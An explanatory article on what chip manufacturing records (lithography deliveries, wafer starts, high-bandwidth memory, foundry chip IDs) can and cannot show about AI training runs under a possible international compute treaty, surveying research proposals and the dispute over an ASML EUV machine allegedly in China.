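# What chip production data can and cannot tell an AI treaty about training runs

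## From silicon wafer to training run: what a treaty would have to know

Chip production data are records and estimates of how many advanced chips the world's factories make. They cover deliveries of chipmaking equipment, the silicon wafers processed, the memory placed beside each processor, and the finished chips that leave packaging plants. AI governance researchers are interested in these figures because building the most capable AI models takes very large numbers of specialized chips, which only a few firms can make. If governments agreed to limit AI training, each would want to check on the others, and chip factories are an obvious place to start.

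Training happens in data centers that may be on a different continent from where the chips were made, often months or years after they left the factory. Getting from a factory's chip count to a claim such as "no one in this country has trained a model above the agreed size" takes several steps, and each step needs its own evidence. Understanding those steps requires some knowledge of how chips are made and what a training run involves.

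### The making of an AI chip

Chip production starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 millimeters across. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and other machines etch that pattern into the material underneath. The factory repeats this cycle for dozens of layers to build up the circuits. Older advanced lithography machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 193 nanometers in the best versions. Newer machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and can print much finer lines in a single pass.

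The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and leads the market for advanced DUV machines, where it competes with Japan's Nikon. A factory without EUV can still make fairly fine circuits by printing one layer in several DUV passes, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has made AI processors for Huawei this way, so counting only EUV machines would leave out some AI chips.

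Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the leading AI chips but do not manufacture them. They order them from a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. *AI Chip Components*, from the research organization Epoch AI, estimates that TSMC has the vast majority of world capacity in the "3 nm" and "5 nm" generations of chipmaking. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced AI chips at about 90 percent.

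Foundries and analysts measure a factory's activity in wafer starts, the number of wafers it begins to process in a given period, usually a month. Each wafer holds many copies of the same circuit and is later cut into individual dies, one per copy. The yield is the share of dies that work. The Nvidia H100, which much of the field uses as a yardstick, has an unusually large die, so only about 60 fit on a 300-millimeter wafer. At an illustrative yield of 70 percent, 1,000 wafer starts produce 42,000 working dies, compared with 30,000 at 50 percent. Manufacturers guard their yields closely, so an outsider who knows the exact number of wafer starts can still misjudge the number of working chips by a wide margin.

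A working die needs fast memory to become a usable AI chip, because AI calculations move huge quantities of numbers in and out of memory, and ordinary memory is too slow to keep the processor busy. Designers therefore surround the die with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of vertical stacks of memory dies with a very wide connection to the processor. Nearly all leading AI chips need HBM, and three companies supply it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

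The next step, advanced packaging, joins the logic dies (the ones that do the arithmetic) and the memory stacks into a single unit. TSMC's version, CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", sets them side by side on a base that connects them. TSMC essentially controls this capacity too. Nvidia's H100 has one logic die per package, while its later Blackwell chips commonly have two, so even an exact count of good dies does not convert directly into a count of chips.

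Epoch AI regards logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the three main bottlenecks in AI chip production, and all three have been in short supply since 2023. Its researchers start with estimates of how many chips each designer sold, adjust for inventory and manufacturing delays, and work backward to the wafers, packaging and memory those chips must have used. A treaty would need the reverse calculation, in which inspectors with access to factory records work out the number of chips from these inputs.

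A treaty would also have to specify the stage of production at which a chip counts. At the end of September 2025, some Blackwell chips had used logic wafers but had not yet been packaged or fitted with memory, so Epoch AI's estimates show wafer consumption for them but no packaging or high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A wafer count on that day would have included these unfinished chips, which could not yet run anything.

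The steps so far are "upstream", meaning they happen before anyone sells a finished AI chip. After the sale, server makers mount the chips on boards, often eight to a machine, and add ordinary processors, storage and network equipment. The data center provides the building, cooling and a large supply of electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a companion database on who holds the chips, uses the rule of thumb that a facility draws roughly twice as much power as its AI chips alone, so a cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about 14 megawatts.

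Chips also appear in sales data before they are in use. Vendors such as Nvidia record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler with no plans to run the chips. Installation then takes further weeks or months.

### What a training run is, and how to measure one

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for any input. A training run is the computation that sets or further adjusts these parameters. The system processes a batch of data, calculates how far its output was from the target, shifts every parameter slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. Developers call the long first phase, which uses a vast body of text and other data, pre-training, and the later refinement post-training. Running a finished model to answer users' requests is called inference. The same chips can do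 pre-training, post-training, and inference.

The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that it took. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Four quantities determine the total:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilization × running time

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's theoretical top speed that the run actually achieves. Chips lose time while they wait for data or for one another, and when hardware fails. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common number format in training. At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 H100s running for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, would perform roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic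 risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

A training run could reach the same total with 30,000 chips in 30 days, or with 2,500 chips in just under a year. If utilization falls to 20 percent, the original 10,000 chips need 180 days. A factory count helps estimate the number of chips, and the type of chip determines the performance of each one. Utilization and time depend entirely on what happens in the data center.

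Training runs are also growing fast. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the computing needed to train frontier models, the most capable of their day, has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade. At that pace, the largest run grows about fourfold each year.

Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert chip counts into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI divides a chip's 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. For chips that do not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses 16-bit speeds.

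The H100-equivalent (H100e) compares chips by peak arithmetic speed and leaves out memory and networking, which can determine how well a chip performs in a large run. It is also based on 8-bit speed, which for an H100 is about twice the 16-bit speed, so estimates of how many FLOP a stock of H100e could perform can differ by a factor of two depending on the precision assumed.

### Five questions

Suppose that a treaty set a ceiling on training compute. To judge whether a country had kept to it, the other parties would need answers to five questions:

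1. How many AI chips exist?
2. Where are they?
3. Do their operators use them together, as one machine?
4. What do the chips compute?
5. When do they compute it?

Factory data address the first question directly. Dies, memory stacks and packages pass through a small number of plants, and counting them there gives the number of new chips, with some error. That count still needs to be supplemented, because many chips left the factory before any treaty began and others have since failed or gone out of service. Manufacturers could not answer any of the other questions on the list from their own records alone.

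Production data cannot show where chips are after they leave the plant, so a treaty would need another way to track them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Alternatively, each chip could carry a secure component that proves its rough position by how quickly it responds to servers around the world. Both methods need a starting list of chips, which could come from declarations and inspections or from production data gathered by monitoring fabrication plants. Epoch AI has one of the most detailed public accounts of who owns AI chips, but it does not cover which countries the chips are in. Epoch's separate map of large data centers covers only a minority of the estimated world total.

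The third question arises because a large run normally needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results over very fast connections. Production data cannot show which chips will work together, because buyers decide that later and can change it. Developers can also train one model across several sites, which is called distributed training. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run this way, so inspectors might have to watch even fairly small data centers.

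Ownership records reveal little about what the chips compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from cloud companies, so the records would list much of their capacity under Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon or Google. Those companies divide their chips between cloud customers, their own AI laboratories and products such as advertising and recommendation systems, and Epoch AI says it is quite unclear which use is largest. The main solution proposed in the literature is compute accounting. A data center keeps a register of its jobs, a verifier checks the register, and the operator then shows that the unregistered chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

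A chip's production date shows only the earliest time it could have been used in a training run. The chip may sit in a warehouse, enter service a year later and then run one job after another for several years. A treaty that permitted runs begun before a certain date, or that capped compute per model, would therefore require records of when each job started and stopped.

Specialists disagree about how soon the later questions could be answered reliably. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that the amount of compute, its location and its division between training and inference can be verified "today or in the near future", though rivals who do not trust each other would first need much better security against tampering. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about large training runs, which they judge difficult to verify overall. They expect most of the mechanisms they survey to need years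 of research before they could be deployed, although physical access for inspectors could often substitute for the missing technology. Their assessment is more useful for a treaty between great powers because they assume that a well-resourced state is trying to cheat.

### Where governments stand

No treaty limiting AI training is in force. In late November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking member states to begin discussions on a shared framework for AI risk, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The nearest official steps came in September 2026, when the White House reached a voluntary accord with six technology companies, and the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. Treaty provisions to cap or verify training compute exist only as published proposals.

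On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on "super intelligence," the administration's name for AI. Its text, quoted at length in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, commits each company to internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and an oversight committee of the board. None of these commitments concerns chip supply or the size of training runs. They were still voluntary on November 2, when the law firm Arnold & Porter described them in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

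The US-China track has moved slowly. China's foreign ministry announced a round of talks for November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected at most a system for notifying each other of incidents, not comprehensive AI governance. That system was not yet operational in mid-November, according to a Reuters account repeated in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen a few days later. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included the point, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. VOA also reports that Trump has declared US opposition to "any form of globalist regulation"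 of the technology.

Another agreement, a declaration on AI supply chains, deals more directly with chip production. The United States and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, signed it in November and, VOA reports, agreed to act together against theft, smuggling and disruption. It aims to secure supply among friendly states and does not include China. The Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, did not sign it either.

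## Three views of how far production data can take a treaty

Governments have not yet had to decide how much a treaty should rely on chip production data, but researchers have studied the question for several years. Their answers fall into three groups. One group would base verification on tracking chips from the factory onward. Another would use production data as a supporting check and determine compliance inside data centers. A third, more skeptical group thinks any count of chips is becoming a less reliable guide to what their owners can train.

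The groups overlap a good deal. Aaron Scher co-wrote both the main case for tracking chips and a leading paper on data-center checks. Some people who want governments to count chips have also given some of the clearest warnings about the limits of those counts.

### Track chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organization that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, make the fullest case for tracking chips from the factory onward. They give three reasons for doing this instead of searching for data centers.

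One view is that a determined government could hide the data centers that matter. If distributed training lets many clusters of 5,000 chips work on one model, a verifier has to find each of those clusters. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centers worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so one more building with that load would not stand out. A state could also find power away from the public grid. The United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts. The work chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so matching a 6-megawatt cluster would take about 1.5 megawatts three years later.

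Scher and Thiergart say a state could probably hide such clusters "if they have the chips to begin with." The case for watching factories depends on that condition, because a government can disguise a building and its power supply but still has to get the chips, and for now nearly all of them come from a few well-known plants.

Chips are also closer than data centers to what a treaty would regulate. If every country had to declare all its data centers above 5 megawatts, the list would run to hundreds or thousands of sites, including some that handle a government's classified networks, and most would contain no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power went to work other than AI. AI's share has probably grown since then, which weakens this point somewhat. Inspectors who got inside would still need to find out whether the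 building held AI chips and what those chips were doing, so it might be simpler to track the chips from the start.

The remaining argument is that AI chip production is concentrated. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabrication plants that it depends on, run by only a few companies, while there were at least 25 times as many data centers above 10 megawatts. They add that many other verification methods work only if nobody can make AI chips in secret, so even a treaty that relied on data-center checks would need some assurance about factories.

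They conclude that an agreement would probably benefit from monitoring both chips and data centers. They think monitoring data centers may be enough when a government regulates its own companies, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable between rival states. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the paper repeats the advice to track primarily chips, because many data centers do not train AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure.

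*The Closing Window*, by another MIRI researcher, Barnett (2026), includes production tracking in a plan for restraining AI development. States would ban training above a set amount of compute and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers. They would then track production closely, so that new chips went only to those sites. Barnett calls this "considerably easier" than finding chips that companies have already sold. New manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature, so a rival supply chain could not appear quickly.

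That advantage lasts only while the supply chain stays narrow. Barnett therefore wants governments to allow sales of chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept verification later. He also suggests that if a state will not open its military sites to inspectors, its rivals could combine satellite images, analysis of power infrastructure and records of chip deliveries to check that it has not diverted chips there. Such evidence would be weaker than an inspection, but a government might find it easier to accept.

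### Check compliance where the chips run

Since a factory count cannot show how anyone uses the chips, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, put the data center first. Three of the five authors work at RAND, an American research institute. They divide verification into four tasks, in which the verifier has to confirm that:

- the declared AI work happened as declared;
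- the declared models, data and code meet the rules;
- known data centers did no large-scale work that they failed to declare;
- nobody has hidden data centers, or large scattered collections of chips, that could be used for violations.

Production data help mainly with the last task, for which Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of randomly sampled chips from manufacture until destruction, perhaps with identifiers that are hard to fake. They also mention documents from companies that supply data centers, but only in a list of 15 supplementary methods, each of which either cannot complete a task alone or has weaknesses that a determined state could clearly exploit.

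They want all four checks because a cheating state needs to defeat only one, and it will choose the one most likely to miss the violation. The whole system is therefore about as good as its weakest check. Suppose, for illustration, that factory counts and chip tracking would expose a hidden cluster 95 percent of the time, while checks inside declared data centers would expose a forbidden run only 30 percent of the time. The state would use its declared chips, and the verifiers would catch it about 30 percent of the time. Improving the factory count until it exposed 99 percent of hidden clusters would not raise that figure.

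Factory data remains useful for the same reason. If verifiers watched declared data centers perfectly but did not know how many chips existed, a cheating state would build a hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that would refuse to run forbidden work. Even with such chips, verifiers would first have to find the plants that make them, and perhaps the older clusters without the safeguard.

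Compliance itself would rest on compute accounting. In their words, the aim is to show that "all large-scale AI compute use is accounted for in compliant activities." By "large-scale" they mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months, which leaves small projects and most consumer hardware alone. They describe six largely independent layers of evidence:

1. security features inside the chips;
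2. devices that tap the data links between chips;
3. sensors that measure quantities such as power use;
4. whistleblower programs;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence.

Tracking chips from manufacture is one part of this scheme, not a separate layer. The programs that rely on people could start with little preparation, though their reliability is unclear. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

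Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar position in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Without a rival's help, a state can use satellites and intelligence work to learn the "broad shape" of the rival's activities, such as its investment in chips or power. Outside estimates of chip production offer the same kind of knowledge. Details of what a state computes are "not reliably available to other states," so Harack and colleagues think rules on computation need checks in which the monitored state takes part.

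They still focus on hardware, because chips are physical objects and easier to control than data or algorithms, but they would put the controls in the data center. One of their schemes would install special-purpose monitoring equipment beside the AI chips and send the evidence to a separate data center, inspected by both sides, that analyzes it without exposing secrets. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computation today but could do so after five years of serious effort.

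Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions. They assume that developers can train large models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly reduce the compute needed for a given capability. These are among the skeptics' main arguments, so the proposals should hold up even if the skeptics are right about them. Harack and colleagues also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to cover.

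Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed an earlier version of this approach, which would verify rules on large training runs by monitoring the computing hardware. As an Effective Altruism Forum post, *a new model for compute center verification*, describes the plan, chips would save occasional snapshots of the training they performed. An international agency would track supply chains and deliveries to see who was gathering enough chips to train large models. Inspectors would use this supply data to decide where to look, then examine the snapshots to find out what training had happened there.

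In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list ten methods without ranking them. These include inspecting chip plants to count the chips they make and inspecting data centers to assess their size and whether they follow the rules. The researchers expect every method to have gaps, so they recommend combining several to cover each other's weaknesses. Even so, they think data center inspections could probably detect an unauthorized training run only if the chips kept logs of their activity, which a production count cannot replace.

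### Chip stocks as a weakening guide

People who want to verify training through hardware assume that chips and training are linked closely enough for a treaty to control training by controlling chips. Skeptics doubt that this link will last. In an early statement of that doubt, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) described the relationship between compute and risk as "highly uncertain and rapidly changing." She also argued that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will emerge at a given scale.

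Hooker criticized compute thresholds, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, rather than the use of chip production data. Her objection still matters for production data, because a treaty would use a chip count mainly as evidence about compute. If compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, the number of chips in a country is an even worse guide.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the most common objection is that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate of about threefold a year, at which a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. Barnett reports estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s to train today, fewer than 4,000 would be enough after three years at the threefold rate, and fewer than 2,000 after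 one year at the sixtyfold rate. A hidden stock of 5,000 chips that looked harmless when a treaty began could therefore be enough for a violation within three years.

Supporters of governing AI through compute accept much of this. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) call compute a good lever for regulation but write that hardware and software progress "will over time erode the effectiveness of many compute governance mechanisms." Supporters and skeptics disagree mainly about how much a treaty could achieve before that happens.

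Restrictions might even speed up the erosion, because a treaty that limited the supply of chips could encourage research that makes chip counts less informative. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that thresholds give developers one more reason to use less compute, and that US export controls have put most Chinese companies under the same pressure. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question whether blocking access to compute increases algorithmic progress, or whether progress itself depends on having chips for experiments. Barnett's plan would address the problem by also restricting some AI research, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

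A developer can also improve a model without another large training run. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can produce similar abilities with much less compute. Developers can also let a finished model work longer on each problem, which is called inference scaling. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach" of regulating models by training compute, because a model below the limit might come to match those above it. However, a model at the level of GPT-4 might make poor use of 100,000 times more inference compute unless researchers first did substantial work on it.

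Inference scaling weakens a chip count less than it weakens a training threshold, because running a model for longer also uses chips. Barnett similarly argues that if dangerous levels of inference take a great deal of compute, they may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

Distributed training is a more direct threat to chip tracking. Scher and Thiergart describe a run that needs 100,000 H100s, split across 20 data centers with 5,000 each. They think that if splitting the run made it 30 percent more expensive, a government intent on cheating could easily afford the difference. Customer identity checks could fail in the same way. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* discusses SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law. It would have required data centers to check a customer's identity only if the customer used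 enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. A developer who divided a run among several providers might stay below that level at each one.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that decentralised training could widen access to powerful models and have "no off-switch," but leaves open whether methods that need little communication between sites can keep up with the largest conventional runs. It also calls for a precise estimate of how much computing power people could pool from consumer graphics chips and small data centers.

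The final reason for doubt is that chips may come from plants outside the supply chain that other countries can observe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility that countries will build their own chip industries, "removing the current opportunity for control via the centralized supply chain." Wasil and colleagues write that countries could get around customs monitoring by making chips locally or using older ones. Scher and Thiergart add a more speculative danger, that extremely capable AI systems might discover new ways to make advanced chips that bypass the observed plants.

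Defenders of compute rules reply that an imperfect measure can still be useful. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), regulators should treat thresholds as "one tool among many," revise them as technology changes and combine them with tests of what models can do. Baker and colleagues concede more to the skeptics. They think it is probably impossible to prevent violations at a fixed amount of compute forever, and they would use verification to watch the most advanced models so that societies can prepare before similar abilities spread. If societies needed more time, they say, a costly option would be to limit the manufacture and purchase of AI chips. Production data would then matter directly, because verifiers could not enforce such a limit without counting the chips.

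### Four points in dispute

The three groups part on four questions, and a treaty's negotiators would need at least a provisional answer to each.

1. How exact is the count? If factories had made ten million H100-equivalents (H100e) and inspectors' total was off by 2 percent, the error would cover 200,000 of them, enough for 40 clusters of 5,000 H100s. That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to find hidden chips by subtracting the known stock from the number produced. It matters less to Baker and colleagues, who would check random samples of chips and have several other ways to detect a hidden cluster. Skeptics would add that the tolerable error shrinks every year, as fewer chips become enough for a dangerous run.

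2. How many chips go missing after they leave the factory? Besides smuggling, Barnett worries that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand or refuse to include those in military data centers. Most AI computing power currently sits in relatively few large data centers, which makes tracking easier. He points out, however, that the absolute number of missing chips matters more than their share of the total, because a small share of a very large stock may still be enough for a large training run.

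3. Does the stock of chips limit what a country can train? Scher and Thiergart note that an organization with more compute also benefits from better algorithms, so the largest owners may continue to have the most capable models. If a treaty is concerned with the most advanced models of the day, watching those owners may be enough. If it is meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger, smaller owners will eventually be able to cross that level too, and a limit based on today's chips will become too loose.

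4. Which provisions matter most? Barnett's plan depends on a ban on training above a compute limit and on control over where new chips go, so production data are central to it. Baker and colleagues also have in mind rules that require developers to test advanced models for security risks, reduce those risks before deployment or share access with other countries. Factory records could not show whether a developer had done any of these things. Skeptics would put more weight on tests of what models can do, and inference scaling gives them reason to ask for rules on how people use finished models as well.

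## What equipment makers and chip factories can observe

The precision of a chip count depends on the records that companies keep as a chip moves between plants. ASML knows where it installed a lithography machine, TSMC knows whose design it printed, and SK Hynix knows who bought its memory, but no company sees the whole process. The companies keep these records to bill customers, plan production and trace faults, not to verify a treaty.

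### Equipment makers

An equipment maker records the model, buyer and delivery date of each machine it sells, and usually the plant where its engineers installed it. It also knows the machine's top speed, which limits what the plant can produce. Suppose a DUV machine exposes 250 wafers an hour and runs 20 hours a day, making 5,000 exposures. If each finished wafer needs 50 exposures on that type of machine, one machine can support at most 100 finished wafers a day. If the design needs 25, the limit is 200.

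The equipment maker does not know which design the customer is printing, so it can calculate the maximum number of AI chips a machine could help produce but not the actual number. In an October 2026 interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, Nick Brown, co-founder of the think tank Center for Technology and Statecraft, gave the example of ASML's NXT:1980i, which China can still buy. This immersion DUV machine, which prints through a thin layer of water, is good enough for 7-nanometer logic chips and for HBM2E, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei's AI processors use chips of this class, but the same machine can also print smartphone processors.

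A delivered machine may not be in use. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough of ASML's DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

Outsiders have to estimate even the deliveries. ASML's accounts break down sales by region, with China at 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 14 percent in the second. Brown and his colleagues estimate that China imported about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025, close to two-thirds of ASML's immersion exports. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the number of DUV machines thought to be running in Chinese plants at more than 300. A treaty body with access to ASML's delivery list could replace these estimates with an exact number.

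Governments hold some of the same information in their export license files. The Dutch foreign ministry told Reuters that every item on its control lists needs an export license (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China after report of US concern*). The files therefore cover the most sensitive machines, but export controls do not apply to most of the older DUV tools, parts and services that ASML sells to China.

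### The dispute over an EUV machine in China

EUV machines should be the easiest equipment to track. Only ASML makes them, in small numbers, and its most advanced models are about the size of a school bus and weigh 180 tons. Export restrictions have kept ASML from shipping any to China. Even so, in 2026 the US government questioned whether ASML knew where all of them were.

Bloomberg's *Trump team questions ASML over fears banned EUV chip machine reached China* reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's senior leaders in a series of meetings that one of the company's EUV machines might have reached China. After a meeting with Lutnick in April, ASML began circulating a document in Washington that listed 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 decommissioned, with none in China. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that ASML told American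 officials it knows the exact location of all 340.

ASML bases its claim on servicing and remote monitoring. It says its staff maintain the machines constantly, its systems detect any loss of connection, and customers cannot move a machine without its help. A government that distrusted ASML would want someone else to check these assurances.

American officials have not published any evidence for their side. Several told Bloomberg anonymously that they had evidence that ASML had shipped to China special equipment for transporting EUV machines, along with components that could be used in them. They said the proof was too sensitive to disclose and would not say whether they had seen evidence of a complete machine in China. ASML denies shipping to China an EUV machine or any part specially designed for one.

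People briefed on Lutnick's allegation described it to The Economist as "unverified" yet "not unfounded." Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said on July 2 that his government was not then investigating it. There was still no public evidence for the allegation on July 29, when *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the case. In November, IO+ still said that ASML had not shipped EUV machines to China.

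Many industry experts think it highly unlikely that anyone shipped a complete machine to China, but some believe components may have arrived through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. Even an accurate list of 340 complete machines could miss this trade in components. To cover it, a treaty would also need the suppliers' sales records and an account of what happened to the parts of decommissioned machines.

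Even a complete machine would be of limited use to China without outside help. Gilli and colleagues argue that Chinese engineers could learn a good deal about its components and some of its design choices, but would still lack supplier relationships, experience in making thousands of processes work together, and the ability to keep the machine running. For a treaty, one diverted machine would matter less than a Chinese industry able to build its own machines.

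ASML's records would not include Chinese-built machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. It had not produced working chips, and the Chinese government wanted it to do so by 2028. Most industry experts consider that date unrealistic, and The Economist reports that a fully functional machine could be a decade away.

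The dispute has lasted partly because each side relies on information it does not share in full. Treaty inspectors could do better, because 340 machines are few enough to visit individually and check by serial number against ASML's shipping records. Chipmakers and host governments would have to let them in. Inspectors would also need to check that ASML had made only 340, perhaps by comparing that total with the number of mirror sets its supplier Zeiss had delivered.

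The argument has since widened to include the older DUV machines. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress on April 2, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies 150 days to match US restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China. If they did not, Washington could impose the restrictions itself. The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November. According to Metro's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026), sponsors have attached the bill to the US defense budget, which makes it harder to stop, and Sjoerdsma expects a vote in mid-December.

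If the bill passes, ASML will learn much less about Chinese factories, because it will no longer deliver machines there or send engineers to maintain those already installed. Chinese suppliers have already begun to fill the gap. They planned to build five DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first buyers, according to The Information, as cited in CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026). Twenty machines would be less than a quarter of the number China has been importing each year, but none of them would appear in a foreign company's delivery records.

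### Foundries

A foundry such as TSMC knows far more about the chips. It has the customer's design, which it needs to make the masks, the plates whose patterns a lithography machine projects onto the wafer. It also records how many wafers it started, how many dies passed its tests, where it sent them and who paid.

A foundry can partly infer a chip's purpose from its design. A very large die with tens of billions of transistors and connections for several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably meant for AI. The foundry also knows the yield, but it cannot directly see what the customer does with the dies after delivery.

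TSMC can probably identify individual dies too. Many chips carry an electronic chip ID (ECID), a number that the manufacturer writes permanently into the silicon, usually by using a current to break tiny links called eFuses. Under an industry standard from 2013, the number typically gives the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer.

The manufacturer writes each chip's ID by breaking fuses while testing the wafer, before packaging. An inspector can read it years later by attaching an inexpensive adapter to test pins on the circuit board, without opening the chip. Someone who wanted to disguise a chip could corrupt the ID by breaking more fuses, but an unreadable or impossible ID would look suspicious. To change the ID to a chosen number, they would have to strip the package off each chip they wanted to hide and rebuild part of its circuit with a focused ion beam.

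In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, Naci Cankaya worries that an employee working for smugglers or a foreign state could alter TSMC's record of these IDs, and proposes that the company protect it by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former employees of the company, over the alleged theft of secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometer process. Investigators found that they had taken more than 1,000 photos of confidential images on company screens. Someone with such access might also be able to delete entries from the record.

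The proposal uses a Merkle tree, which works as follows:

1. TSMC puts each chip ID through a hash function, which turns any input into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the input produces a completely different string.
2. It joins the strings in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process until only one string is left, called the root.
3. It publishes the root, and publishes a new one each time it adds a batch of chips.

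Nobody can learn from the root how many chips were made or who ordered them, because the IDs can't be recovered from it. If a dispute arose, TSMC could show the full record to inspectors with security clearance, who would recalculate the root and compare it with the published one. If anyone had removed or changed even one ID, the two roots would differ.

Inspectors could also check one chip without seeing the rest of the record. In a record of 16 million IDs, they would need about 24 other hashes to connect that chip to the root, because each step up the tree halves the number of hashes. Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that identify secure websites, has used this method for more than 2.5 billion entries since 2013.

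A match with TSMC's published fingerprint would prove that nobody had changed the record since publication. It would not prove that the record was complete, because TSMC might have left out a batch of chips beforehand. Cankaya considers this unlikely, since a government would have had to want secret chips before the issue became important and pressure TSMC without anyone noticing. This argument works well for a fingerprint published today that covers past production. It is weaker for chips made after a treaty begins, when governments would have an obvious reason to keep some out of the record.

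The fingerprint would not show where a chip went either, which Cankaya calls the harder question. If inspectors found a chip in an undeclared data center, they could use its ID to trace it to a wafer and then to TSMC's customer. That customer might have sold the chip to a distributor that resold it. Cankaya mentions a 2019 proposal by Zhang and Guin in which every company in the supply chain would sign for a chip when passing it on, but all of those companies would have to take part.

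The scheme also assumes that TSMC has the record. Cankaya infers this from the age of the standard and from a foundry's need to track yields and faults, and he cites no confirmation from the company. The inference is reasonable, but chip designers sometimes hire other companies to test their wafers, so those companies might hold some of the IDs instead. Before relying on the record, negotiators would need TSMC to say how far back it goes and whether it covers every customer.

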